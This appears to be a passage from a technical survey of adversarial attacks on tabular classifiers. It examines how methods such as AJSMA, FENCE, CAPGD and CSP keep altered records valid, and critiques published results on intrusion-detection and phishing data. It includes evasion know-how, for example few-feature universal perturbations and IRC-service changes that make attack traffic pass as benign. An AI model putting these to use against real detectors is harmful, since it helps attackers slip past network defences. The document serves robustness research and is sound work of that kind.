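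All the distances so far treat each feature separately. Dividing a change by the feature's standard deviation, as He and colleagues do for one of their measures, gives more weight to changes in features that normally vary little. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although the ℓ2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. If bytes and packets normally rise together, raising one and lowering the other produces a much more unusual record than raising both.

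The argument for measuring size this way is that a defender has normally never seen the original record, and so is more likely to notice an unusual record than a large change. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* applies this idea to the attack itself. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a record into a short code (8 or 16 numbers here) and the other rebuilds a record from that code. The attack changes the code in small steps until the rebuilt record fools the classifier. The second network always outputs exactly one value per categorical feature, so the rebuilt record cannot break a one-hot rule, and a single step size in the code works for every type of feature.

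The paper counts a result as an outlier if its code lies too far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance. It then defines the in-distribution success rate as the attack's success rate times the share of results that aren't outliers. For a standard neural network, the results were:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Outliers | In-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FGSM | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
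| Adult | Autoencoder | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | FGSM | 94.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing | Autoencoder | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German credit | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German credit | Autoencoder | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The method depends heavily on the accuracy of the autoencoder. On the German credit data, with only 1,000 records to learn from, the autoencoder reproduced just 74% of the categorical values correctly. Each record has 11 categorical features, so about three of them would change before the attack began. This makes the method unsuitable for an attacker who controls only a few fields.

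The outlier measure also has weaknesses. Multiplying the two rates assumes that successes are no more likely to be outliers than failures are. If half of the attempts succeed and exactly those are the outliers, the true in-distribution rate is 0%, but the formula gives 25%. The published test also compares the Mahalanobis distance with a threshold meant for its square. For a latent vector of 16 numbers, the threshold would be 26.3 instead of 5.1, so the test misses many outliers if the implementation follows the published formula. The attack also generates its records with the same autoencoder that the test uses to detect outliers, which may favour them over records from FGSM and PGD.

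Different versions of the measure can give very different results. On the electricity data, this test found no outliers among the FGSM results for any of the three classifiers. He et al. applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features themselves, used different attack settings, and found outlier rates of 60% to 88% for FGSM, BIM and PGD. An outlier rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the space in which distance was measured, the outlier threshold and the attack settings.

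A record's plausibility also doesn't show whether it is possible. A genuine record can be an outlier, as in a flood of traffic, which is unusual by nature, and an impossible record can lie close to many ordinary ones if it differs from them in a single field. A statistical measure is most useful after a separate check has removed the impossible records, when it can help rank the rest by how conspicuous they would be.

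## Keeping related features consistent

A record can be impossible even when every column holds a permitted value, because some rules link several columns. In a loan application, for example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. An attack can enforce such a rule when choosing each change, repair the record after every iteration, or repair it once at the end. This choice affects how many features change, how far they move and whether the attack succeeds.

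Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of 0.3, card debt of 0.2 and total debt of 0.5, all on the same scale. The target's margin is −0.24. It rises by 0.5 per unit of mortgage and by 1.0 per unit of card debt, and falls by 3.0 per unit of total debt. The attack raises or lowers one feature at a time by θ = 0.1.

| Where the attack enforces the rule | What happens | Features changed | Final margin |
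|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Lowers the total | 1 | 0.06, but the record is impossible |
| While choosing | Lowers the mortgage and the total together | 2 | 0.01 |
| Repair after each iteration | Lowers the total, then recomputes it from its parts | 0 | −0.24 |
| Projection at the end | Lowers the total, then the mortgage to match | 2 | 0.01 |
| Projection at the end | Lowers the total, then the card debt to match | 2 | −0.04 |

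The rule increases the smallest successful change from one feature to two. The repair undoes the attack's only useful step, so the record never changes and the attack stalls, just as it does when 7.4 is rounded back to 7. Whether projection succeeds depends on which feature it adjusts, and a method that does not use the classifier has no basis for choosing the mortgage.

### How AJSMA chooses a feature and a direction

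AJSMA, the method that Sheatsley and colleagues introduced in 2020, enforces rules while it chooses. It changes one feature per iteration and picks the direction separately for each. With α and β as defined earlier, for the target class and for all other classes together, a feature is a candidate if

$$(\alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0) \quad \text{or} \quad (\alpha_i < 0 \text{ and } \beta_i > 0).$$

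The attack raises the feature in the first case and lowers it in the second. The score is |α| × |β|, as in the 2015 maps.

The last sum in the paper's printed formula mistakenly repeats the target's output $f_t$ instead of using $f_j$, the outputs of the other classes. As printed, the second condition would require the same derivative to be both negative and positive, so the attack could never lower a feature. An implementation of AJSMA needs the corrected form given above.

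In the toy classifier, the 2015 attack can use only one of the two features in a run, while AJSMA can use both and starts by lowering x₁, which has the higher score. With derivatives of probabilities, β = −α, so every feature with a nonzero derivative is a candidate.

### Primary and secondary features

To keep records possible, AJSMA divides features into two groups. A primary feature is one whose value limits what other features may be, and a secondary feature places no limits on others. For NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and colleagues chose the protocol as the primary feature, because most of the other columns describe services, flags and contents that depend on it. Each rule has the form

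$$x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n),$$

which means that if primary feature *k* is active, every other feature must take a value from its own permitted set.

The attack learns these rules from the training data. It permits a combination of a primary feature and another feature if at least one training record contains it, and forbids it otherwise. Under the rules learned from NSL-KDD, 112 columns can be active in a TCP record, 27 in a UDP record and 29 in an ICMP record.

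Sheatsley and colleagues picked the primary feature by hand. They suggested that the choice might be automated by ranking features by how strongly each correlates with all the others. When they tried this on groups of features, the protocol scored high, but the timing features scored higher because they correlate with one another. A tester would first have to remove redundant features.

### Forced changes

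Once AJSMA has selected a feature, a second routine checks it against the rules:

1. If the feature is itself primary, the record switches to it.
2. If only one primary feature permits it, the record switches to that one.
3. If several permit it but the current one does not, the record switches to whichever of them has the highest saliency score.
4. If the current primary feature permits it, no switch is necessary.

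After a switch, the routine sets every column that the new primary feature forbids to 0 and drops those columns from the search.

The paper's example starts with a UDP record whose service is TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. The saliency map recommends FTP, a different file-transfer protocol that runs only over TCP. The attack makes one selection, but at least four columns change:

| Column | Before | After |
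|---|---|---|
| Service: FTP | 0 | 1 |
| Service: TFTP | 1 | 0 |
| Protocol: TCP | 0 | 1 |
| Protocol: UDP | 1 | 0 |

Any other column that TCP forbids also becomes 0. Sheatsley and colleagues include these forced changes in the ℓ0 distance, so this step adds at least 4 if one counts columns, or 2 if one counts original features. Counting only the selections would give 1.

However, the ranking leaves out the forced changes. Suppose the target's margin has derivatives of 1.2 for the FTP column, 0.5 for TFTP, −0.4 for TCP and 0.6 for UDP. FTP has the largest derivative, but switching the record from TFTP over UDP to FTP over TCP changes the margin by 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.3, which moves the record further from the target. Including the forced changes in the totals $A_m$ and $B_m$ from the previous section avoids this mistake.

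Setting forbidden columns to 0 also does not always produce a possible record. If a TCP record with the flag S0 switches to UDP, it loses S0, because UDP records permit only SF. The printed routine does not then set SF to 1, so the record has no flag. If a record switches from one TCP service to another, both service columns could be 1, because TCP permits both and the routine clears neither. The paper describes "switching" a service, so the code may handle this elsewhere, but a new implementation needs to treat each category as a single feature.

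A switch also narrows the rest of the search. The routine removes columns from the search and never restores them, so an attack that changes a TCP record to UDP early on has at most 27 columns left. A bad greedy choice therefore does more harm in AJSMA than in JSMA, since it can rule out most of the other features.

The 2020 paper does not state which θ its experiments used. They ran on CleverHans, whose default is 1, but AJSMA may have used a different setting. The value matters because the routine changes a secondary feature only once before removing it from the search. With θ = 0.1, a count of operations on access-control files, one of the features AJSMA raised most often, could move by only a tenth of its range. Anyone who repeats the experiment should try several values.

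### Groups of dependent features in FENCE

AJSMA's rules specify which values may occur together, but they cannot express arithmetic relations, such as an average that must equal a total divided by a count. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) handles such relations, which are common when a program computes features from raw traffic. Its simplest example is a group of four features that must add up to 1. The values (0.2, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34) are possible, but raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 gives an invalid sum of 1.36.

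FENCE sorts dependent features into families, each of which has to change as a unit. In each iteration, the attack:

1. finds the modifiable feature with the largest derivative;
2. if the feature belongs to a family, changes the family's representative feature by an amount proportional to the representative's derivative;
3. recalculates the other members so that the relation holds again;
4. if the record is now too far from the original, halves the change and tries again.

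A family might consist of the number of connections, the total bytes and the average bytes per connection. In a record with 10 connections and 5,000 total bytes, the average is 500. If the attack adds 1,000 bytes, the average becomes 600. If these changes exceed the distance limit, the attack halves the addition to 500 bytes and the average becomes 550. The change in the average uses up part of the allowed distance, so the total can change less than it could on its own. Halving can also leave some of the allowed distance unused. If adding 900 bytes would just have stayed within the limit, the attack still adds only 500.

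FENCE supports relations including ranges, ratios, one-hot groups, fixed sums, quotients and the requirement that an average lie between a minimum and a maximum. A final step translates the altered features back into raw data, for instance by adding network connections. FENCE therefore counts a set of feature values as possible only if some raw data would produce it.

The drawback is that someone has to manually define the families, choose the representatives and write the functions that update them for every new application. The attack also shares a weakness with AJSMA, because the derivative of one representative sets the direction for the whole family. In the loan example, if the mortgage were the representative, the attack would raise it because its own derivative is 0.5, but the total would rise too and the margin would fall.

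### Repair after every iteration in CAPGD

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, present CAPGD, an attack that moves all features at once and then repairs the record. It builds on C-PGD, the earlier attack that adds a penalty for broken rules. Both try to increase

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \text{classification error} - \sum_{\omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega),$$

where the penalty for a rule ω is 0 if the record obeys it and otherwise measures how far the record is from doing so. A penalty discourages violations without preventing them, so C-PGD can end at a record that fools the classifier and still breaks a rule.

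CAPGD's repair operator handles rules of the form *f* = ψ, where ψ is an expression in the other features. After each iteration, it overwrites *f* with the value of ψ. The penalty handles inequalities, such as the rule that a web address must be at least as long as its host name. Many rules in the phishing dataset are inequalities or have the form "if *a* is above 0, then *b* is above 0", which may explain why removing the repair made no measurable difference there. The repair helped only on a dataset of consumer loans, where the attack reduced one network's accuracy to 30.4% without the repair and 6.3% with it.

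The repair can also push the perturbation beyond the tester's limit. CAPGD first pulls the record back to within an ℓ2 distance of ε and only then repairs it. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the attack has raised the mortgage and the card debt by 0.35 each, a distance of 0.495. The repair raises the total by 0.70, which increases the distance to 0.86. Simonetto and colleagues check the distance again after the repair and count such a record as a failure. Skipping this second check would overstate the attack's success within ε.

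The derivatives that guide CAPGD do not take the repair into account. In the loan example, the derivatives tell an attack that moves all features to raise the mortgage and the card debt and to lower the total. With steps of 0.1, the repair then sets the total to 0.7, and the margin falls from −0.24 to −0.69. The penalty gives little help, because a repaired record obeys the equation and has no penalty to reduce. A tester can correct the derivative of each feature by adding its effect through *f*:

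$$\frac{dg}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the mortgage this gives 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, and for the card debt 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0. The attack should lower both, and the mortgage is the better choice.

### CAPGD's adaptive step size

C-PGD reduces its step size on a fixed schedule. In iteration *k* of *K*, the step is

$$\varepsilon \times 10^{-\left(1 + \lfloor k / \lfloor K/7 \rfloor \rfloor\right)}.$$

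Simonetto and colleagues ran C-PGD for 10 iterations, so the inner fraction rounds down to 1. The steps are then ε/10, ε/100, ε/1000 and so on, which add up to about 0.11ε. If the attack scales every gradient to length 1, as is usual under ℓ2, it can cover only about a ninth of the distance the tester allows. This alone could account for much of C-PGD's poor performance in their comparison.

CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε and halves it only when progress slows. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

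- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased $\mathcal{L}$;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value of $\mathcal{L}$ has not improved since then.

The paper's formula gives the first condition in this form, but the sentence introducing it gives the opposite condition. With 10 iterations, the checkpoints fall after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. For ε = 0.5, the step starts at 1 and could shrink to 0.016 if the attack halved it at every checkpoint.

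The attack also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within ε, in case the original is surrounded by impossible records. Simonetto and colleagues removed each component in turn and found that the adaptive step often mattered most. For one network trained on hospital data, accuracy under attack was 10.2% with the adaptive step and 42.3% without it. The comparison does not show how sensitive CAPGD is to the starting step. A tester who uses many integer or binary features still needs the type rules from the previous section.

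### Learning rules with Valiant's algorithm

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues moved the enforcement to the end of the attack. They also replaced the hand-picked primary feature with rules learned by a general method that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Each rule is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The algorithm starts with every possible clause and removes any that a training record violates.

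With two binary features and two training records, (0, 0) and (1, 1), it works as follows:

| Clause | Record (0, 0) | Record (1, 1) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1 | Fails | Holds | Removed |
| x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0 | Holds | Holds | Kept |
| x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1 | Holds | Holds | Kept |
| x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0 | Holds | Fails | Removed |

The two remaining clauses together require x₁ and x₂ to be equal. The algorithm needs no examples of impossible records, which datasets rarely contain.

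A condition on a categorical feature can name a set of values. Suppose the training data contain SSH (remote login) and DNS (name lookup) over TCP, and DNS and NTP (clock synchronisation) over UDP. The algorithm finds the clause "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which means that SSH requires TCP. It also finds "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS", which means that NTP requires UDP.

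Both clauses name two services. The tester sets *k*, the largest number of values that a clause may name for each feature, and Sheatsley and colleagues used *k* = 1 in their experiments. The example then has six possible clauses, such as "TCP or SSH", and the training records rule out all six. No rule remains, so the attack may combine SSH with UDP. They chose *k* = 1 because it yields the most permissive rules and therefore the strongest attacker.

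Numeric features such as packet rates have too many values to list, so the method first groups the values with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. Each cluster becomes a range, and the rules treat ranges like categories. Learning the rules for NSL-KDD took just over three days, most of it spent on clustering. Because the number of possible clauses grows exponentially with the number of features, Sheatsley and colleagues cut the dataset from 41 features to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The remaining features yielded 5,330 clauses.

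Some of the learned rules agree with what experts know. For example, if a machine refuses a TCP connection, the record has the flag REJ and its byte count must be 0, because the dataset counts only bytes sent after the connection opens. The rules reject a REJ record with a nonzero byte count.

### Projection with a solver

After the attack, Sheatsley and colleagues check each altered record against the clauses. If it breaks any, they pass it to DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), an algorithm that searches for values satisfying a set of clauses. DPLL sets one value at a time, works out what follows from it, and goes back to change an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction.

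Without a limit, the solver could rewrite the entire record and lose the attack's changes. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore let it alter at most 20% of the features and fix the rest. They count how many clauses each feature's value satisfies and free the features with the lowest counts, which they consider most likely to cause the conflict. With 11 features, the solver can change at most two, so the projection can add no more than 2 to the ℓ0 distance. It can also reduce the distance if it restores an original value.

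The limit on how many features the solver can change does not restrict how far it moves them. DPLL returns any values that satisfy the clauses, not necessarily the nearest ones. It also does not take the classifier into account, so the corrected record may no longer be misclassified. Raising the limit makes it easier to find a valid record, but also makes the correction more likely to undo the attack.

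For clustered numbers, the final change depends on the gaps between clusters. Suppose a feature's values fall into the ranges 0.25 to 0.50 and 0.75 to 1.00, and the original value is 0.50. An attack with steps of 0.01 might raise it to 0.70. The projection then moves it to the nearest edge of whichever range the solver selects, either 0.50 or 0.75. The final change is therefore 0 or 0.25, even though each step was 0.01.

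Sheatsley and colleagues stopped enforcing the rules in every iteration because of the same gap. In their early experiments, enforcing them each time had confined some records to small "archipelagos" of permitted values. A single step from 0.50 leads to 0.51, and an immediate correction returns the value to 0.50. If the attack can pass through impossible records, it can cross the gap and leave the correction until the end. AJSMA and FENCE instead change linked features in one move, but neither can jump over a gap in a single feature's range.

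### The Constrained Saliency Projection

The solver often failed on records altered by PGD, which moves every feature in every iteration. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one feature per iteration. Its saliency map uses the same condition as AJSMA and keeps the sign of α:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i \text{ and } \beta_i \text{ have opposite signs,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

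The attack selects the feature *i* with the largest $|S_i|$ and updates it:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \theta_i \,\operatorname{sgn}(S_i).$$

The step size $\theta_i$ is 0.01 for continuous features and 1 for binary and categorical ones. For an untargeted attack, CSP uses the correct class in place of the target and reverses the sign of every derivative.

CSP helps the solver because it leaves fewer features to correct. After 10 iterations, PGD may have changed all 11 features. If five of the new values conflict with the rules, a solver that can alter only two features is unlikely to repair the record. CSP will have changed at most 10 features, and usually fewer because it can select the same feature repeatedly. After 10 iterations, about 10% of CSP's records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's.

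However, CSP ranks features by their derivatives alone, although its binary steps are 100 times as long as its continuous ones. Ranking the possible moves instead of the features, as in the previous section, would correct this. It would also make the attack flip categories more often, which could violate more clauses, so a tester should check whether the gain remains after the projection.

### When the learned rules are wrong

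Rules that an algorithm extracts from data can forbid records that are possible, or permit records that are not. A small example from the 2021 paper can show both errors. One feature takes the values A to D, the other takes 1 to 4, and the data contain four records: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1). Valiant's algorithm gives different rules depending on *k*:

| *k* | Records permitted, out of 16 | Permitted although unseen |
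|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (D, 2), (D, 3), (D, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | (D, 4) |
| 3 | 4 | None |

If D can occur only with 1, the rules for *k* = 1 permit three impossible records. If (D, 4) is possible but rare, the rules for *k* = 3 wrongly forbid it. The four records fit both cases, so the tester cannot determine from the data which setting is right.

Rules based on packet sizes could forbid too much. Most packets on the internet are either small or large. If a dataset contained no medium-sized packets, the clustering would leave a gap and the rules would treat those packets as impossible, although a computer can send them. Sheatsley and colleagues also found a rule that required failed connections to a certain service to be spread over several destinations. This pattern came almost entirely from probing attacks in the data, and TCP does not require it. An attacker could probe a single machine, but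 the rules would reject the resulting record.

A tester who uses such rules counts workable attacks as failures, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues introduce a similar bias in their loan dataset by setting each feature's limits to the lowest and highest values in the training data. An applicant who earned slightly more than anyone in that data would count as impossible.

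Sheatsley and colleagues measured how often this error affects ordinary records. Rules learned from the training data alone rejected 401 genuine test records (1.7%) in NSL-KDD and 14 (0.45%) in a phishing dataset. They conclude that the rules generalise well, but adversarial examples tend to be unusual records, so the rate may be higher among them. The number of clauses for NSL-KDD fell from 5,874 to 5,330 when the algorithm used all the data. If nothing else changed, about 9% of the original clauses had survived only because the training data contained no counterexample.

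AJSMA's rules illustrate the opposite error. NSL-KDD has separate columns for the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues gave these columns as an example of features that are derivatives or inverses of each other. The co-occurrence rules permit both columns because both occur in TCP records, but the rules do not link their values. The attack could set the first to 1 and leave the second at 0.5, which would mean that all connections went to the same service and some went to different ones. Such records count as successes, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is.

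Faulty data make this error more likely. Valiant's algorithm deletes a clause after a single counterexample, and AJSMA permits a combination after it appears once in the data. One corrupted record can therefore remove a true rule, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain such a record.

If the rules are too strict, a successful attack still demonstrates a weakness, but an attack may fail because the rules wrongly exclude a record it needed. If the rules are too loose, a successful attack needs a further check, but a failed one is more convincing because the attack had more freedom than a real attacker would. A rule set can have both faults, in which case the direction of the overall bias is unknown. A tester can estimate each error by counting how many genuine held-out records the rules reject and how many deliberately broken ones they accept, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did for CaFA.

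## How much constraints reduce an attacker's success

The two most detailed studies of whether domain constraints protect a classifier share three authors but seem to disagree. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard attack violated domain constraints, and that enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the classifier's accuracy.

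The two studies measured different things. The first ran an attack with the constraints built in and compared its success on network records with its success on images. The second ran an attack without constraints and compared its success before and after enforcing them. Both results can be true, because constraints may make one attack's examples ineffective while another attack still fools the classifier almost every time.

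### Near-total success in 2020

The 2020 experiments used two datasets with constraints and two without:

| Dataset | Classifier inputs | Accuracy before the attack | Domain rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 123 | 77% | Yes |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 75% | Yes |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 98% | No |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 82% | No |

On the network data, AJSMA altered attack records until the classifier output "benign". Sheatsley and colleagues report success rates above 95%, comparable to those on images. One NSL-KDD run, on half of the test set, shows which records they counted:

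| Group | Records |
|---|---|
| Benign traffic, not attacked | 4,856 |
| Attacks that the network already classified as benign | 2,532 |
| Attacks that AJSMA tried to alter | 3,884 |
| Total | 11,272 |

In the third group, AJSMA succeeded on 99% or 100% of the records in each attack class. It changed 4.18 of the 123 columns on average, or 3.39%. The original JSMA changed a similar share of the pixels on MNIST, 4.02%, but this amounted to 32 pixels.

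Leaving out the 2,532 records makes sense because the network already missed them before any alteration. But they are 39% of all attack records in the sample, so the network detected only 61% of attacks to begin with. AJSMA reduced the detection rate to less than 1%.

Sheatsley and colleagues do not report running AJSMA on NSL-KDD without the rules, so their results show that the attack succeeds despite the rules, but not how many extra changes the rules forced. Results on images are a poor substitute because images differ from network records in many other ways. The rules were also loose. They left 112 of the 123 columns open to a TCP record, and AJSMA could switch a UDP record to TCP to make more columns available.

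### One change for many records

AJSMA computes a separate change for each record. Sheatsley and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that fool a classifier on many records. They began by applying every change AJSMA had produced to every test record, and found a handful that worked on many of them. These mostly involved the features that AJSMA changed most often.

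Histogram Sketch Generation is a simple method that counts how often AJSMA raised or lowered each feature and combines the *n* most frequent changes into an "adversarial sketch". The sketches were built from one half of the test set and applied to the other half, so that they were tested on new records.

Some sketches fooled the network on every record. Changing only three features was sometimes enough to fool it on more than 80% of the records. Sketches with six to nine features also fooled most of the other classifiers (logistic regression, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier) more than 70% of the time.

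It is less certain that all the altered records were possible. A sketch that raises the column for one service leaves the record's old service at 1 unless it also lowers the old service's column, which differs from record to record. Sheatsley and colleagues say that the sketches obey the domain's rules, since the counts include the changes that AJSMA made to satisfy them. However, they do not describe checking each finished record, so some may have ended up with two services.

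The researchers also measured how often adversarial examples transfer, or fool a classifier other than the one they were made for. They split the training data into five parts and trained a classifier on each. On the network datasets, an average of 73% of AJSMA's successful examples also fooled another of these classifiers. For sketches that changed about 4% of the columns, or five columns on NSL-KDD, the average was 97%.

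Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that AJSMA's examples transfer less well on complex data because the attack stops as soon as it crosses one network's class boundary, and another network's boundary may lie elsewhere. A sketch makes all of its changes whether or not it has already crossed the boundary. Their explanation fits the traffic-sign experiment described earlier, where continuing after the first success improved transfer.

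The transfer rates may be somewhat too high because they include every changed record that the second network classifies as benign, including any it would have classified as benign without the change. This could matter for a network that misses 39% of attacks, although two networks trained on similar data probably miss many of the same records.

### Control over only a few features

Altered attack traffic must also still work as an attack. Checking this would require replaying the traffic on a network like the original, which is hardly feasible for data from 1998. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore asked whether AJSMA could succeed if it could not change some of the features, regardless of which ones.

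They trained a new network on the full NSL-KDD training set and selected attack records that it classified correctly with the highest confidence. They took 100 records from each of three attack classes, but only 17 from the fourth, intrusion from a remote machine, because the network had classified only 17 of those correctly. For each number of locked features from 1 to 41, they tried every possible set or, if there were more than 1,500, a random sample of 1,500. Running the attack on all 317 records with each of the resulting 55,723 sets took 17,664,191 runs. The paper calls all of these adversarial examples, but the number includes failures, among them the 317 runs in which every feature was locked.

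AJSMA's success rate began to fall noticeably when it could change only about 12 features, and it was just under 50% with five. Sheatsley and colleagues infer that tighter constraints "would have little impact on the success of the adversary". That fits the results down to about 12 features, but not the result at five.

The average also doesn't show how much success depends on which five features the attacker controls. A 50% success rate could mean that every set of five works on half of the records, or that half of the sets work on all of them. Sets also differ in how many columns they let the attacker change. About a third of possible sets include the protocol, the service or the connection flag, and the service alone covers dozens of columns.

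Real restrictions aren't random. For example, a flooding attack must keep its high packet rate, which a classifier is likely to use to recognise it. Locking the features an attack needs could therefore reduce the attacker's success more than locking the same number of features at random.

It is unclear whether the protocol rules applied in this experiment. Sheatsley and colleagues write that the attacker "must obey the TCP/IP protocol", but the only change to AJSMA they describe is removing the locked features from its search. Obeying the protocol can conflict with keeping features locked. For example, if the protocol is locked and AJSMA selects a TCP service for a UDP record, the routine printed in the paper switches the protocol to TCP and sets all columns that TCP forbids to 0, without checking whether any of these features are locked.

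So either some locked features changed, the code contained a check that the paper doesn't mention, or the protocol rules were turned off. The 50% figure is reasonable evidence about an attacker who controls few features, but weak evidence about one who must also obey the protocol rules.

### Invalid examples in 2021

The 2021 study used the 11-feature version of NSL-KDD and a 10-feature dataset of phishing websites, on which the classifier was about 94% accurate. Sheatsley and colleagues compared PGD with their own Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), using the same step sizes for both, and counted an attack as successful if it produced any wrong class.

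The solver could change at most two features to repair a record. If the record still broke a rule after that, the researchers counted it as correctly classified.

| Result | PGD | CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Records that broke a rule after 10 iterations | nearly 60% | 10% at worst |
| Records that broke a rule, highest rate | 82% | not stated |
| Records that the solver could not bring into line | about 40% on phishing | almost none |

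The 34% gain in accuracy also comes from PGD on the phishing data. It appears to mean 34 percentage points.

The comparison isn't quite even, because PGD can change a record more than CSP can. In 35 iterations with steps of 0.01, PGD can move every continuous feature by 0.35, while CSP has to divide its 35 steps among all the features. This may partly explain why CSP's records break fewer rules.

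Enforcing the rules can raise measured accuracy in two ways. The repair may undo the attack, or it may fail, in which case the record counts as correct. Suppose PGD fools a classifier on all of 100 records, and 60 of them break a rule. If the solver can't repair 40 of these, and 15 of the 20 it does repair are classified correctly again, accuracy rises from 0% to 55%, with 40 of those points coming from failed repairs.

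Sheatsley and colleagues found that after few iterations, the solver could repair most of PGD's records, but the classifier labeled many of the repaired ones correctly. After many iterations on NSL-KDD, more records could not be repaired, so the classifier's accuracy rose as the attack went on. A real attacker would stop earlier, so it would be fairer to check each record at every iteration and count the attack as successful if any version satisfied the constraints and was misclassified.

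An adversarial example may still exist when a repair fails, because the solver only tried changing two features of one particular record. The solver could repair nearly all of CSP's records under the same rules, so many of PGD's failures come from the way PGD changes records.

### Why the results differ

On NSL-KDD, the dataset that both studies used, they differed in almost every setting:

| Setting | 2020 | 2021 |
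|---|---|---|
| Attack | AJSMA | PGD and CSP |
| Original features | 41 | 11 |
| Rules | Columns that may be active under each protocol | Clauses that link the values and ranges of the features |
| Enforcement | During the attack | After the attack |
| Goal | "Benign" | Any wrong class |
| Keeping the attack's behaviour | No separate rule in the main experiment | Features stay within the values seen in the record's own class |
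| Records counted | Attacks not already classified as benign | The whole test set |

Two of these differences can't explain why constraints seemed more protective in 2021, because both should have made the classifier look weaker that year. The 2021 attack could succeed by reaching any wrong class, which is never harder than reaching one particular wrong class. The 2021 accuracy also includes records that the classifier got wrong before the attack, whereas the 2020 success rate leaves out attack records that had already passed as benign.

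The requirement to stay within the values seen in each class probably made the attacks harder, but it doesn't explain the 34-point difference. It applied during both the attack and the repair, so it affected both sides of the comparison.

The timing of enforcement may be a better explanation. AJSMA corrects each record during the attack and continues until the record is misclassified or there are no changes left to try. The 2021 experiments repaired PGD's output only once, at the end, and didn't resume the attack if the repair restored the correct class. Enforcing the 2021 rules earlier in the attack had trapped some records between gaps in the permitted ranges, but AJSMA's rules have no such gaps.

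The two rule sets also had nothing in common on NSL-KDD, because all the 2020 rules depend on the protocol and the reduced dataset of 2021 has no protocol column. The 2021 rules were probably too strict. PGD could break them by moving a value into a gap, which AJSMA's rules would have allowed, so some of the 82% may be unusual records that a real network could produce. AJSMA's rules were probably too loose, since they allow some contradictory values, and part of its success may come from impossible records.

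The choice of attack also made a large difference. Under the 2021 study's rules for the phishing data, CaFA succeeded far more often than the study's own attacks. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from attacks that handled the rules badly. The classifiers may also have differed, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

Constraints can still meaningfully reduce the success of an attack that respects them, as CaFA's results on the bank data under stricter and weaker rules showed. The 2020 paper's conclusion is therefore too broad. Its experiments show only that one loose set of rules failed to protect classifiers against an attack designed around those rules. The 2021 figures show that PGD performs badly under stricter rules, but they don't establish how successful a better attack could be.

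### Skewed data and a weak classifier

In nearly all of its NSL-KDD examples, AJSMA set the service to IRC, an old chat protocol, and raised the count of operations on access-control files. Sheatsley and colleagues found that training records with IRC or a high count of these operations were overwhelmingly benign. The network had apparently learned to associate these values with harmless traffic.

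This supports the objection that AJSMA may have succeeded in the 2020 results only because the dataset is old and lopsided, and might do worse against a classifier trained on better data. Sheatsley and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute some of the networks' fragility to such skewed features. The high transfer rates also fit this explanation, because networks trained on separate parts of one dataset, and even other types of classifier, can all pick up the same misleading pattern.

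The two changes also raise doubts about validity. Setting the service of an attack on a web server to IRC can produce a record that obeys every TCP rule, but the record no longer describes an attack on a web server, so the change may be useless to the attacker. The 2021 study would have blocked this change for any attack class that never appeared with IRC in the data, but the 11 features of its reduced dataset include neither the service nor the file count. Their absence could be another reason why its attacks succeeded less often.

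However, the random-restriction experiment suggests that these two features are only part of the story. A random set of five out of 41 features includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{39}{5}}{\binom{41}{5}} = 1 - \frac{36 \times 35}{41 \times 40} \approx 0.23.$$

Even if AJSMA had succeeded on every record whenever it controlled the service or the file count, those successes would account for a success rate of only 23%. The actual rate was just under 50%, so at least half of the successes came from feature sets that included neither. Other features may be skewed too, and the experiment used a new network that may have relied on different ones. Rerunning the main attack with the service and file count locked would test the objection directly, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

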